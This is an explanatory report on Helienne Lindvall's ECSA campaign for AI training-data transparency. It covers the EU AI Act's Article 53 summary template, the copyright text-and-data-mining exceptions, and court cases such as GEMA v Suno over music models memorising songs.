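# Helienne Lindvall's campaign for AI training-data transparency under the EU AI Act

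## Who is Helienne Lindvall, and which rules is the campaign about?

Helienne Lindvall is a Swedish songwriter and former music-business columnist for the Guardian. Since February 2022 she has been president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA), a Brussels group that lobbies for people who write music. Since 2023 she has campaigned on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or music after training on large collections of existing works. She wants AI companies to disclose the music they train on, ask permission to use it and pay for it. Much of the campaign concerns the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which came into force in August 2024 and requires the makers of large AI models to publish some account of their training material. How much they must disclose depends on a few lines of legal text, which refer to a 2019 copyright law.

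### From session singer to ECSA president

Lindvall grew up in Stockholm, where she studied singing, composition and classical guitar at a performing-arts high school. She worked as a session singer and recording artist in Stockholm and New York before settling in London. She had not planned to write for other people. In Connects Music's *Helienne Lindvall*, an interview from late 2020, she recalled that one of her own demos reached the head of Universal Music Publishing Scandinavia, who asked whether she would write for other artists. She signed with BMG instead, but ended up at Universal when it later bought BMG's publishing business.

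Her co-writers since then include the DJ Roger Sanchez and the Swedish hit writers Jörgen Elofsson and Patrik Berger. In 2016 her song "A Better Man" reached the UK's national final for the Eurovision Song Contest, according to ECSA's *Helienne Lindvall*. Songwriters live largely on royalties that other companies calculate, and Lindvall also covered this subject as a journalist. She started writing about music for the Guardian in 2007, according to her speaker's page for the 2014 re:publica conference. Her weekly column "Behind the Music" ran until August 2012 and covered the whole music business, including copyright. She started a second column, "Plugged In", that September.

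Long before AI, Lindvall worked on missing song credits. She was head of business and songwriter relations at Auddly, a database where a song's creators record who contributed what. The songwriter Max Martin and Abba's Björn Ulvaeus backed it. Auddly's founder complained that "millions of dollars aren't finding their rightful owners" because nobody keeps clean data when a song is created. PRS for Music's *Auddly launches #MetadataPays awareness campaign* describes the company's campaign to teach writers that incomplete data costs them royalties. Publishers surveyed for the UK government's *Music streaming metadata report* said their records fully identified a song's writers 75% to 100% of the time where one publisher held all the rights, but only 30% to 40% where a publisher held part of them.

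Streaming pay was the other long-running complaint. Lindvall sat on the board of the Ivors Academy, the British association of songwriters and composers, chaired its awards committee and belonged to the unit that planned its campaigns. In 2020 the Academy and the Musicians' Union launched #FixStreaming, which called for an inquiry into the streaming economy, and a parliamentary inquiry followed. Lindvall told Connects Music that streaming had mostly benefited the bigger labels, "while those who created the music have been left behind". She said performers had been hard to recruit to the cause before the pandemic, because touring covered their losses.

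The clearest statement on opaque contracts comes from the Ivors Academy rather than from Lindvall personally. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, the Academy objected to the cost of auditing royalty accounts and to the non-disclosure agreements that come with an audit. It asked for a right for several creators to audit together and share the cost. This complaint resembles the later one about AI, in that creators cannot check what a company has done with their work because the company holds the records.

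ECSA's board elected Lindvall president on 14 February 2022, after Alfons Karabuda's 15 years in the post. In the statement ECSA published, she promised to work for an industry in which European writers are "respected, credited and rewarded as they should be", but did not mention AI. She then represented the Ivors Academy on the board. By her re-election in March 2025 for another three years, she represented SKAP, the Swedish association of songwriters and composers, according to CIAM's *ECSA elects new Board* (2025). She also sits on SKAP's board, and ESNS's *Helienne Lindvall*, a speaker page for a Dutch music conference in January 2027, still lists her as ECSA president.

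### What ECSA is

ECSA dates from 2007. According to its *Activity report 2025* (2026), it has 57 member organisations in 29 countries and represents over 30,000 professional composers and songwriters. The members are associations, such as SKAP or the Greek Composers' Union. ECSA divides its work among three committees for popular music, art and contemporary music, and film and other audiovisual music.

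ECSA lobbies only for music writers and does not license music or collect royalties, unlike the companies and societies that handle music rights. A record label finances recordings and usually owns them. A music publisher owns or manages songs in return for a share of the income. A collective management organisation, such as GEMA in Germany or STIM in Sweden, licenses many authors' works together and distributes the money. STIM told the newsletter Can't Get Much Higher that it represents more than 110,000 songwriters, and its members also include publishers.

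ECSA does have ties to the collecting societies, though. Seven of them, including GEMA and France's SACEM, sponsored the conference it held at the European Parliament in March 2025, and societies of this kind would handle much of the money if AI companies had to buy licences. ECSA's other support is an EU grant from the Creative Europe programme, which runs from 2025 to 2028.

ECSA publishes much of its work on AI jointly with other groups. For instance, 12 other organisations of authors, performers and creative workers signed the open letter it sent to the EU's culture ministers in May 2025. Statements in such letters are the coalition's position, and Lindvall might word them differently.

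### Two sets of rights in one track

A recorded track carries two sets of rights. One covers the song, that is, the melody and the words. It starts with the people who wrote them, who often pass some or all of it to a publisher. The other covers the recording, which the trade calls the master, and it usually belongs to a label. (Performers have rights in their performances too, which they commonly sign over to the label.)

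Whitney Houston's recording of "Run to You", from the film *The Bodyguard*, belongs to the record company's side of the business, while the song itself, which Allan Rich co-wrote, belongs to the writers' and publishers' side. If another singer records it, there will be a second recording with a different owner, but still only one song. Lindvall told Connects Music that she had no idea Rich had co-written it until she heard him sing it at a songwriting camp near Nashville.

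Streaming services pay record labels for the sound recording and publishers for the composition, as Tom Frederikse explained to a committee of the UK Parliament. The payment for the composition may be split further, because co-writers can have different publishers. When Lindvall works with Sanchez, for example, he usually brings a basic track and she writes the melody and lyrics over it, so the song has at least two authors. Among the publishers in the *Music streaming metadata report*, the average number of writers per work ranged from 1.6 to around 4, and songs that had charted had more writers.

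A company that wants to license a track for AI training therefore needs permission for both the song and the recording, and a contract with a label may cover only the recording. ECSA raised this problem in November 2025, after the major labels had announced deals with several AI companies. It objected that the terms were secret and called for parity between the rights in songs and the rights in recordings.

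### Why training makes copies

To train a music model, a developer first collects and stores audio files, often in enormous numbers. Software turns each file into a sequence of numbers. The model then receives a piece of music with something missing, such as the next fraction of a second or detail hidden under added noise, and predicts the missing part. A training program compares the prediction with the real music and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the next prediction is a little better. After many rounds, the parameters reflect patterns in the music, such as which chords tend to follow which, how a snare drum sounds, and where a chorus arrives. Text models learn from lyrics in much the same way. Once training ends, the developer can delete the files, because the model runs on its parameters alone.

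Copyright matters from the first step, because downloading a file makes a copy of it, and so does converting it or loading it into a computer's memory. Under a 2001 EU directive, authors, performers and record producers each have the exclusive right to permit or forbid even temporary copying of what they made. A developer working in the EU therefore needs either permission or a legal exception. Whether the finished parameters contain copies of some works is a separate question.

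### Articles 3 and 4 of the Copyright Directive

The relevant exceptions are in the 2019 Copyright Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by June 2021. They concern text and data mining. The directive defines this as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research. They may keep the copies in secure storage, for instance to verify their results. Rightsholders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids this mining is unenforceable.

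Article 4 is much wider. It lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining for any purpose, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), however, the exception applies only where rightsholders have not "expressly reserved" the use of their works "in an appropriate manner". For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example. Such a reservation is usually called an opt-out. It can be an instruction in a website's robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site that automated programs should leave alone, or a clause in the site's terms of use.

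Under Article 4, a company may mine a work without asking or paying unless a rightsholder has opted out, in which case it needs a licence. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 4 covers the training of generative AI, which hardly came up in the debate when the EU adopted the directive.

### Article 53 of the AI Act

The AI Act leaves those copyright rules as they are and adds duties on top. The duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models able to perform a wide range of tasks. Two of them concern copyright and training data:

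- Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies".
- Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", on a template from the AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that supervises these models.

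Providers of open-source models have to meet both, although the Act exempts most of them from other paperwork. The legislators also wrote in the preamble that the copyright policy should apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever the training took place.

The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed". In recital 107, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, the legislators wrote that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". They suggested listing the main data collections and describing other sources in a narrative. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise and enforce their rights, but the legislators also noted the need to protect trade secrets.

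These duties apply less clearly to a dedicated music generator. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines proposing a rough test, under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A model that produces only instrumental music could fall outside that test, while one that sings lyrics is harder to classify.

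### From proposal to enforcement

- **21 April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act. The draft contains no duty to disclose training material.
- **14 June 2023:** The European Parliament adopts its version, which adds a summary of the copyrighted works in the training data.
- **December 2023:** Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a compromise, with the summary still in it.
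- **1 August 2024:** The Act enters into force.
- **November 2024 to July 2025:** Independent experts draft the code of practice, a voluntary document that tells providers how they can meet their duties. ECSA sends written comments on successive drafts. The Commission publishes the final code and the template for the training-data summary in July 2025.
- **2 August 2025:** Article 53 starts to apply to new models. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027.
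- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's power to enforce these duties begins.

From that last date the Commission can demand documents from a provider and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under recital 108, the AI Office checks whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary, but it does not check the training data work by work for infringements. A songwriter who suspects that a company copied a particular song still has to sue under national copyright law.

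## What did Lindvall want from the AI Act, and why do its transparency rules disappoint?

By September 2023 the AI Act had reached the trilogue, the closed talks in which Parliament, the member states' governments and the Commission agree on a law's final wording. Parliament's version already required a summary of copyrighted training material, but on 26 September ECSA and other organisations of authors, performers and creative workers asked for more. Their *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft EU AI Act* demanded informed consent, fair pay and "absolute transparency". Developers would have to disclose any protected work they copied for training and any personal data, including a performer's voice and likeness. Anyone using generative AI would also have to label the results visibly or audibly. The coalition rejected in advance an exception for "evidently creative, satirical,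 artistic or fictional" works.

The other demands depended on disclosure. The coalition wrote that neither the opt-out nor the EU's data protection law had "a slightest chance to work" without strict transparency duties for developers. An author who does not know that a company copied their song can hardly object or ask for a fee.

Two months later a similar coalition feared that the text was getting weaker, because technology companies and some governments wanted fewer obligations. In CMU's *Creator groups call for EU AI Act to retain strong transparency obligations* (2023), Lindvall said developers must not train on works without their authors' "knowledge and consent", and that this called for "mandatory transparency requirements, without broad exception loopholes". Helen Smith of IMPALA, the European trade group for independent record labels, agreed. She told CMU that developers should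 also have to keep records, which labels would need when negotiating licences.

Article 53 gave the coalition part of what it wanted. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, with no exemption for open-source developers. But the coalition had asked for disclosure of any protected work, not just a summary. On consent, the article only requires developers to respect opt-outs, and it does not oblige anyone to pay. For labelling, Article 50 requires developers to mark AI output in machine-readable form and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are deepfakes. The deepfake duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical works, which is close to the exception the coalition had rejected.

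Some of what Lindvall later blamed on the Act's implementation was therefore already in the law.

### The code of practice

The Commission published three documents in July 2025 to put Article 53 into effect: the code of practice, the template for the training-data summary, and guidelines on which models the duties cover. On 20 August Lindvall told the culture website Creatives Unite that all three were "toothless and disappointing". She said the code contained only weak commitments and the template was too general to show authors whether a company had used their works. In her reading, the guidelines exempted music generators entirely. She said this left creators with "expensive and lengthy legal battles".

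The copyright part of the code is short. Signatories commit to adopting a copyright policy, taking safeguards against infringement and naming a contact for complaints, according to Desmarais's Euronews article *EU's AI Act doesn't do enough to protect artists' copyright*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines* reported that Meta refused.

None of these commitments lets a songwriter find out what went into a model. The Commission encourages companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy but does not require it. The final code also lacks a measure that matters for music. Under the third draft, of March 2025, signatories would have made reasonable efforts to find out whether other people had followed robots.txt when collecting a dataset. A company can get a great deal of its training material from datasets collected by others.

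The code is voluntary, but Article 53 still binds companies that don't sign it, and they have to show the AI Office in some other way that they comply.

### Could a songwriter find one song in the summary?

The template matters more to Lindvall's campaign because providers have to use it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template and the Commission's reasons for it.

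A provider first identifies itself and the model, and gives the date the model went on sale in the EU. It ticks the types of data it used (text, images, audio, video) and a size band for each. For audio, the bands are under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and more than 1 million. It describes the content in general terms, for example "musical compositions and recordings", and gives the languages and the latest collection date. Then it describes its sources one kind at a time. Finally, it explains how it respected opt-outs and what it did to remove illegal content.

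Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model on a recording of "A Better Man", Lindvall's song from the UK's 2016 Eurovision selection. What she could learn from the summary depends on how the company got it:

| Source of the recording | What the provider must publish | What Lindvall could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Large public dataset | Its name and a link, or a description if there is no link | She could search the dataset for the song |
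| Smaller public dataset | A general description | Nothing about the song |
| Licence from a rightsholder | "Yes", and the type of data | That the company has some licence for audio |
| Private dataset from another company | Its name, if already publicly known; otherwise a description | Usually nothing about the song |
| The provider's own crawler | The crawler's name, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains | That the company copied material from a site that carries the song |
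| Users of the provider's services | "Yes", and a description of the services | That users' material went into training |
| Offline sources, such as digitised discs | A narrative description | The kind of source |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. The row for large public datasets is the only one where Lindvall might find the song itself, but the provider could have filtered the song out before training. A provider that used only part of a dataset only has to describe its general approach to choosing that part.

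The domain list can be long, because providers must name the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. If a crawler took usable content from five million domains, the provider would have to list 500,000. (Small companies may stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.) But a songwriter's own website would probably have too little content to make the list, and an entry for a huge video platform would reveal little about any one song. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular unlisted site, but this is voluntary, and the answer would again be about the site, not individual songs.

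The summary's row on licences is a particular problem for songwriters. The European Commission justified the limited disclosure there on the grounds that rightsholders are parties to the agreements and already know about them, but songwriters often are not parties. If a label licenses the recording, or a publisher licenses a whole catalogue, the writer may learn from the summary only that the AI company has licensed some audio from someone.

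So Lindvall is right that authors cannot generally tell from a completed template whether a company used their works. The Commission does not dispute this, and wrote in the notice that listing specific works "would go beyond the requirement" to provide a summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template gives a better view of the types of content a provider used and of how far the provider met the conditions for lawful text and data mining.

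For individual songs, the Commission refers songwriters to copyright law. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Desmarais that AI companies have to respect rightsholders when they mine works and that the two sides can settle infringements privately. The notice also cites Article 8 of a 2004 EU directive, under which a court can order an infringer to hand over information. Courts issue these orders within infringement proceedings, however, so a songwriter needs some evidence of copying before a court will help them get more.

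### Are Suno and Udio covered?

Suno and Udio generate finished songs, including vocals, from written prompts. In the August 2025 interview, Lindvall said the guidelines "clearly state" that music-generation models such as theirs fall outside the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. This exclusion worried her more than any other part of the package.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a very similar case, without naming either company, in a list headed "Examples of models out of scope". The model generates music from text prompts that include lyrics, and its training took 10^24 computing operations, ten times the threshold. It meets the Commission's rough test because singing lyrics counts as generating speech. But the Commission adds that the model is not general-purpose "if the model can only competently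 perform a narrow set of tasks", and it counts making music as such a set.

Lindvall's reading is therefore correct for a model that only makes music. It goes too far when applied to two named companies, because a model that could also do a range of other things might be covered. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission promises to look at each case individually. But the Commission has also said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so in practice a music company has little reason to publish a summary unless the Commission tells it to.

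The Commission treats image generators differently. It counts text-to-image models as potentially general-purpose because they can produce a wide range of pictures for many tasks, but it does not explain why similar reasoning would not cover a model that can write a jingle, a film cue or a pop song. Midjourney, which makes images and video, has published a summary. In early December 2026, sixteen months after Lindvall's complaint, Suno and Udio were still absent from both the published and the missing summaries listed in *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker run by researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin.

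Companies outside Article 53 still have to obey copyright law, and GEMA has sued Suno under that law. But the Act's disclosure rules may not cover the products that compete most directly with songwriters, which is a more serious gap for Lindvall's members than any missing field in the template.

### Trade secrets and ingredients

On 2 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, ECSA held a conference on authors' rights and streaming. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was there to give the opening remarks. Lindvall spoke first, and in her *Opening keynote* (2026) she called the AI Act's transparency rules weak and said, "Trade secrets protect massive theft."

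She asked the audience to imagine a fast-food manufacturer that had stolen its ingredients, refused to say what they were or where they came from, and expected the farmers to prove the produce was theirs. Coca-Cola may have a secret recipe, she said, but it still has to show what is in each bottle and pay its suppliers. In 2025 she had mostly criticised how the Commission was implementing the Act, but now she called the framework itself "fundamentally flawed" and asked for additional law.

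The companies have used the cooking comparison too. Matthieu Riouf, who runs the image-editing firm Photoroom, said in a 2024 Reuters story that XM republished as *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* that it would be "a dream come true" to see competitors' datasets. He compared the choice of data to the part of a recipe that the best chefs keep to themselves. Rivals who knew which data a company had chosen could copy the choice without paying for the experiments behind it.

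This is a real commercial interest, and recital 107 calls for the European Commission to take trade secrets into account. The Commission tried to do so by requiring different levels of detail for different sources. Providers must disclose the most about public datasets, which anyone can already inspect, and much less about licensed and private ones. They do not have to reveal the exact mix of their data or precisely how they curate it.

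That is roughly Lindvall's distinction between the recipe and the ingredients. Her comparison works well for payment, because Coca-Cola buys its sugar, while a company that scrapes a song hasn't bought it. It works less well for the disclosure she wants, because a bottle's label lists kinds of ingredient, such as sugar or caffeine, without naming the farm they came from. Taken literally, the comparison would support something like the present template. A songwriter would need the equivalent of Coca-Cola's delivery records to learn that a company had used a particular song.

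Open Future, a European think tank that works on open access to knowledge, takes a position between the two. Its paper *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that trade secrets cannot be "a blanket excuse", and that people with legitimate interests need to know the overall composition of the data, the datasets and their sources, how diverse the data is, and how the developer processed it. This would go further than the template in some respects, because companies regard composition and processing as part of the recipe. But it would still describe only collections, so a songwriter could read all of it without learning whether a particular track was used.

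A secret also has to be valuable to a competitor. Riouf's argument has some force for a carefully chosen private dataset. It seems weaker for a plain answer to one songwriter about one song, because a rival would learn almost nothing from it about the rest of the data.

### What the companies have published

In the first months after Article 53 took effect, the largest developers published almost nothing in the required form. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the rules began to apply, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, each came with a very brief description of its training data, far short of what the template requires.

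In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for training-data summaries for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but they did find four from smaller or open projects and a Microsoft document that looked like a summary. They scored all five on up to 242 points for how clearly and fully the provider had given the information (transparency) and whether people could act on it (usefulness).

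The Swiss project Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations" on personal information.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, March 2026) suggested that the companies were exploiting the year in which the duty existed but the Commission could not enforce it. Later counts fit that explanation. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reported that the researchers had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. By early December their tracker had 80, and another 46 models had no summary but, in the researchers' view, needed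 one.

The researchers gave the big developers' summaries mostly mediocre grades. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C. Pleias, a small developer, got the highest grades, with an A+ for both.

Two omissions matter most for a songwriter. As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires a list. Most providers also named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, without saying which version they had used. In the "A Better Man" example, a songwriter's only real leads were a searchable public dataset and the list of domains, and the companies had left out the information needed to follow up either one.

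Other answers are complete but uninformative. Maynard, who compared several summaries on a personal blog, found that Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered "yes" to every category of source. Google answered only three of the six questions.

The good grades can also mislead. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed pictures, scored 95% for usefulness in the January audit, largely because the template requires so little about licensed data. A photographer could not use Bria's summary to find a particular picture. Apertus was trained on public datasets, and its developers say they ran no crawler of their own. Its summary shows that a developer can fill in the form properly, but not how much of a burden full disclosure would be for a company with a large private collection.

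### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, but did not name the companies. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

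Copyright has had to compete with security for attention. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents at the labs. The same month, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the AI Office is now investigating whether the published summaries comply. No fine over a summary had been reported by early December 2026.

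Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Marc du Moulin, ECSA's secretary general, complained to Desmarais in 2025 that the Act "will not be retroactive" and that everything companies had already scraped was "a free lunch". He is right about money, since Article 53 provides no payment. He is only partly right about disclosure, because a summary has to cover old training data too. For older models, a provider may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as it states and justifies them.

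## Does EU law already allow AI companies to train on music?

Article 4 of the Copyright Directive lets anyone mine works unless a rightsholder has opted out, and it largely determines whether companies owe anything for the music they have already scraped. Lindvall thinks it was not meant to cover generative AI. In her June 2026 keynote, she said lawmakers designed the 2019 exceptions "to help universities and researchers", supposedly with minimal harm to authors, when generative AI barely existed. She said AI companies then stretched the exceptions to cover systems whose output "imitates and substitutes us".

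Her premises are at least partly true, but they don't establish that training is illegal. The lawmakers who wrote the AI Act assumed that Article 4 of the Copyright Directive can cover training, and an adviser to the EU's highest court took the same view in November 2026. Songwriters have won in Munich, but mainly because the models could reproduce their songs.

### Did lawmakers have only researchers in mind?

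Lindvall's description fits Article 3, the research exception, but not Article 4, which lawmakers opened to companies. The phrase about minimal harm also comes from a recital about Article 3.

A better version of the argument is about what "mining" means. Nicola Lucchi, a law professor, wrote a 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. According to the trade newsletter Complete Music Update, Lucchi concluded that lawmakers meant Article 4 to cover extracting patterns and factual correlations, whereas generative models "absorb, encode and recombine" the style, structure and expression of works. The lawyer Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober made a similar case in a 2024 study for a German authors' rights group.

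However, the directive lists patterns, trends and correlations only as examples of what mining can produce, and training software does look for patterns. A majority of the European Copyright Society, an independent group of academics, cited this wording in *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) to support their view that the exceptions apply to the development of generative models. They added that the exceptions may not cover every stage of development and do not cover output.

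Lindvall is right that lawmakers could not have foreseen today's music generators. Axel Voss, the German MEP who steered the Copyright Directive through Parliament, told the legal affairs committee in 2025 that Article 4 wasn't written with AI in mind. His account is good evidence of what Parliament discussed, but judges start from the text, and a broadly worded law can apply to technology lawmakers never imagined. Voss also proposed revising Article 4 or creating a separate exception for AI, so he apparently doesn't rely on the current text to exclude AI companies.

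By 2024, lawmakers knew about generative AI. In Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, they told providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the copyright directive, and in recital 105 they referred to the mining exceptions. An opt-out from Article 4 would be pointless for these models if Article 4 never applied to them. Voss's draft report of June 2025 called the AI Act's reference to the directive "inadequate", but that criticism of the policy doesn't explain why lawmakers would have included the reference if training was already outside the exception.

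### Does competition from AI music matter legally?

International copyright law limits the exceptions that countries may create. The limit is the three-step test, which countries adopted in 1967 when they revised the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. The Copyright Directive applies it to both mining exceptions. An exception must:

1. be confined to certain special cases;
2. not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work;
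3. not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests.

Any income songwriters lose to AI output could count at the second or third step of the test. Suppose a listener plays an AI-made ballad instead of Lindvall's "A Better Man", and the ballad copies none of the song's melody or words. Copyright scholar Martin Senftleben argued in *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, that this doesn't conflict with the song's normal exploitation. The second step concerns the market for a particular work, and copyright has never let authors forbid competition in ideas or style. If the ballad did copy the melody, Lindvall could sue over the output without needing the test.

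The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* takes the opposite view, arguing that AI works can conflict with normal exploitation without copying anything if they serve the same purpose as human works, users treat them as interchangeable, and there are enough of them to reduce demand in that part of the market. In her keynote, Lindvall gave some evidence on the number of AI works, citing a report by the streaming service Deezer that people were uploading 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 44% of all uploads. The figure measures uploads rather than listens, and it doesn't show how much income human writers lost.

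The European Copyright Society considers competition from finished models irrelevant to Article 4 "as a matter of law", because the exception concerns copying for training. But it accepts that lost sales of training licences might count. That argument is more promising for songwriters, and GEMA started selling access to a licensed music dataset in July 2026. The argument is a bit circular, because companies have less reason to buy licences if the law lets them train without them.

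Winning at the second step might not help songwriters much. Senftleben pointed out that companies could still train on free material and a few licensed catalogues. The resulting models would compete with everyone, but the companies would pay only the catalogue owners. He prefers the third step, where lawmakers can remedy unreasonable harm by requiring payment. That would meet Lindvall's demand for money but not her demand for consent.

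Other specialists' views are closer to Lindvall's. Replying to Senftleben, the IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argued that the exceptions must pass all three steps in order. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* also finds generative uses incompatible with the test. But according to Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK*, an Amsterdam court rejected an objection based on the test in a 2024 case about a news aggregator's AI-written summaries.

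### What have the courts decided?

The four main cases concern different acts, and only one of them directly concerns a music generator.

| Case | What it concerns | View of the mining exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneschke v LAION, Hamburg | Copying before training | They can cover building a dataset | Appeal ruling, December 2025 |
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich | Memorised lyrics and output | They do not cover memorised works | Under appeal in August 2026 |
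| GEMA v Suno, Munich | Training, memorised music and output | They cover preparation, if access is lawful, but not memorised works | Ruling of July 2026, not final |
| Like Company v Google, EU Court of Justice | Mainly chatbot output | Adviser: they generally cover training | Judgment awaited |

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, downloaded a photograph from an agency's website in 2021 to check whether it matched its description. It then listed the photograph in a free dataset of almost six billion image links, according to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny*. The photographer sued, but the Hamburg Regional Court treated the copying as mining for scientific research, which rightsholders can't opt out of. On appeal, the higher court also accepted that mining exceptions could cover creating the dataset. But it expressly left open whether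 they cover the training that follows, according to Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had unlawfully used lyrics by nine German authors, as Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reported. GEMA had argued that the models memorised the lyrics and reproduced them. The ruling favoured songwriters but did not support the view that Article 4 excludes all generative AI. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI memory is fragile garbage lasts forever* noted that the court accepted the exception for training in principle. The think tank also objected that some of the evidence was thin, including a fragment of fifteen words.

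GEMA's second case, against Suno, involved music rather than lyrics. Suno did not dispute training on recordings of six well-known works, including "Rasputin" and "Forever Young", or taking them from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier. To test whether the model had memorised the works, GEMA's side entered the original lyrics, a title and a musical style, with no instructions about melody or harmony. They obtained recognisable versions after repeating the prompts between four and 176 times, depending on the song.

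The court concluded that the model contained copies of the works even though it stored no audio files. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the judges compared the model's parameters to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail. The judges also held Suno, not its users, responsible for infringing output.

Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court found the exception covers extracting music and converting it into machine-readable form, because this prepares it for analysis, but not keeping the works in the model, which serves no further analysis. The exception didn't cover Suno's extraction and conversion either, because a company that circumvents a technical barrier doesn't have lawful access. Suno also argued that publishing a training-data summary under the AI Act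 would settle its copyright obligations, but the court said a summary doesn't replace a licence.

One passage of the judgment comes close to Lindvall's conclusion. The court wrote that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. But the judges also wrote, "Not all models memorize their training data." Models are more likely to memorise material that appears many times in the training set, so the reasoning may help the writers of "Rasputin" more than the writer of an obscure album track, who would also struggle to prove the song was used.

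That problem of proof has already mattered in the EU Court of Justice's first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian website publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, citing as an example an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the claim rests on a special right for press publishers, not on copyright in the articles.

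On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it refuse to answer the questions about training. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of his opinion, gives his reasons: there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of press publications in any case. Szpunar still gave his view that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. On output, he said a chatbot could infringe if it got around a paywall, or if its answer copied an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer needed the original.

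The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also concludes that the three-step test doesn't require a different reading of the exception. This is the clearest setback so far for Lindvall's legal argument. The opinion isn't binding, though, and Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. The judges are now deliberating and could decide the case without ruling on training.

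In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticised Szpunar's opinion for assuming that publishers can bargain with AI companies, although no competition authority has found that they can. The same doubt applies to songwriters, whose opt-outs have commercial value only if a company would rather pay for a song than do without it.

### Could a songwriter opt out?

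Lindvall argues that even if Article 4 covers training, the opt-out doesn't protect songwriters. Her first objection is that companies "scraped everything" before authors knew how to opt out or had a fair chance to do so. EU countries had to introduce the opt-out by June 2021, before today's music generators appeared, so the right already existed in law. Her claim that companies scraped everything is impossible to verify, although the Munich court found that Suno's training set contained millions of complete recordings.

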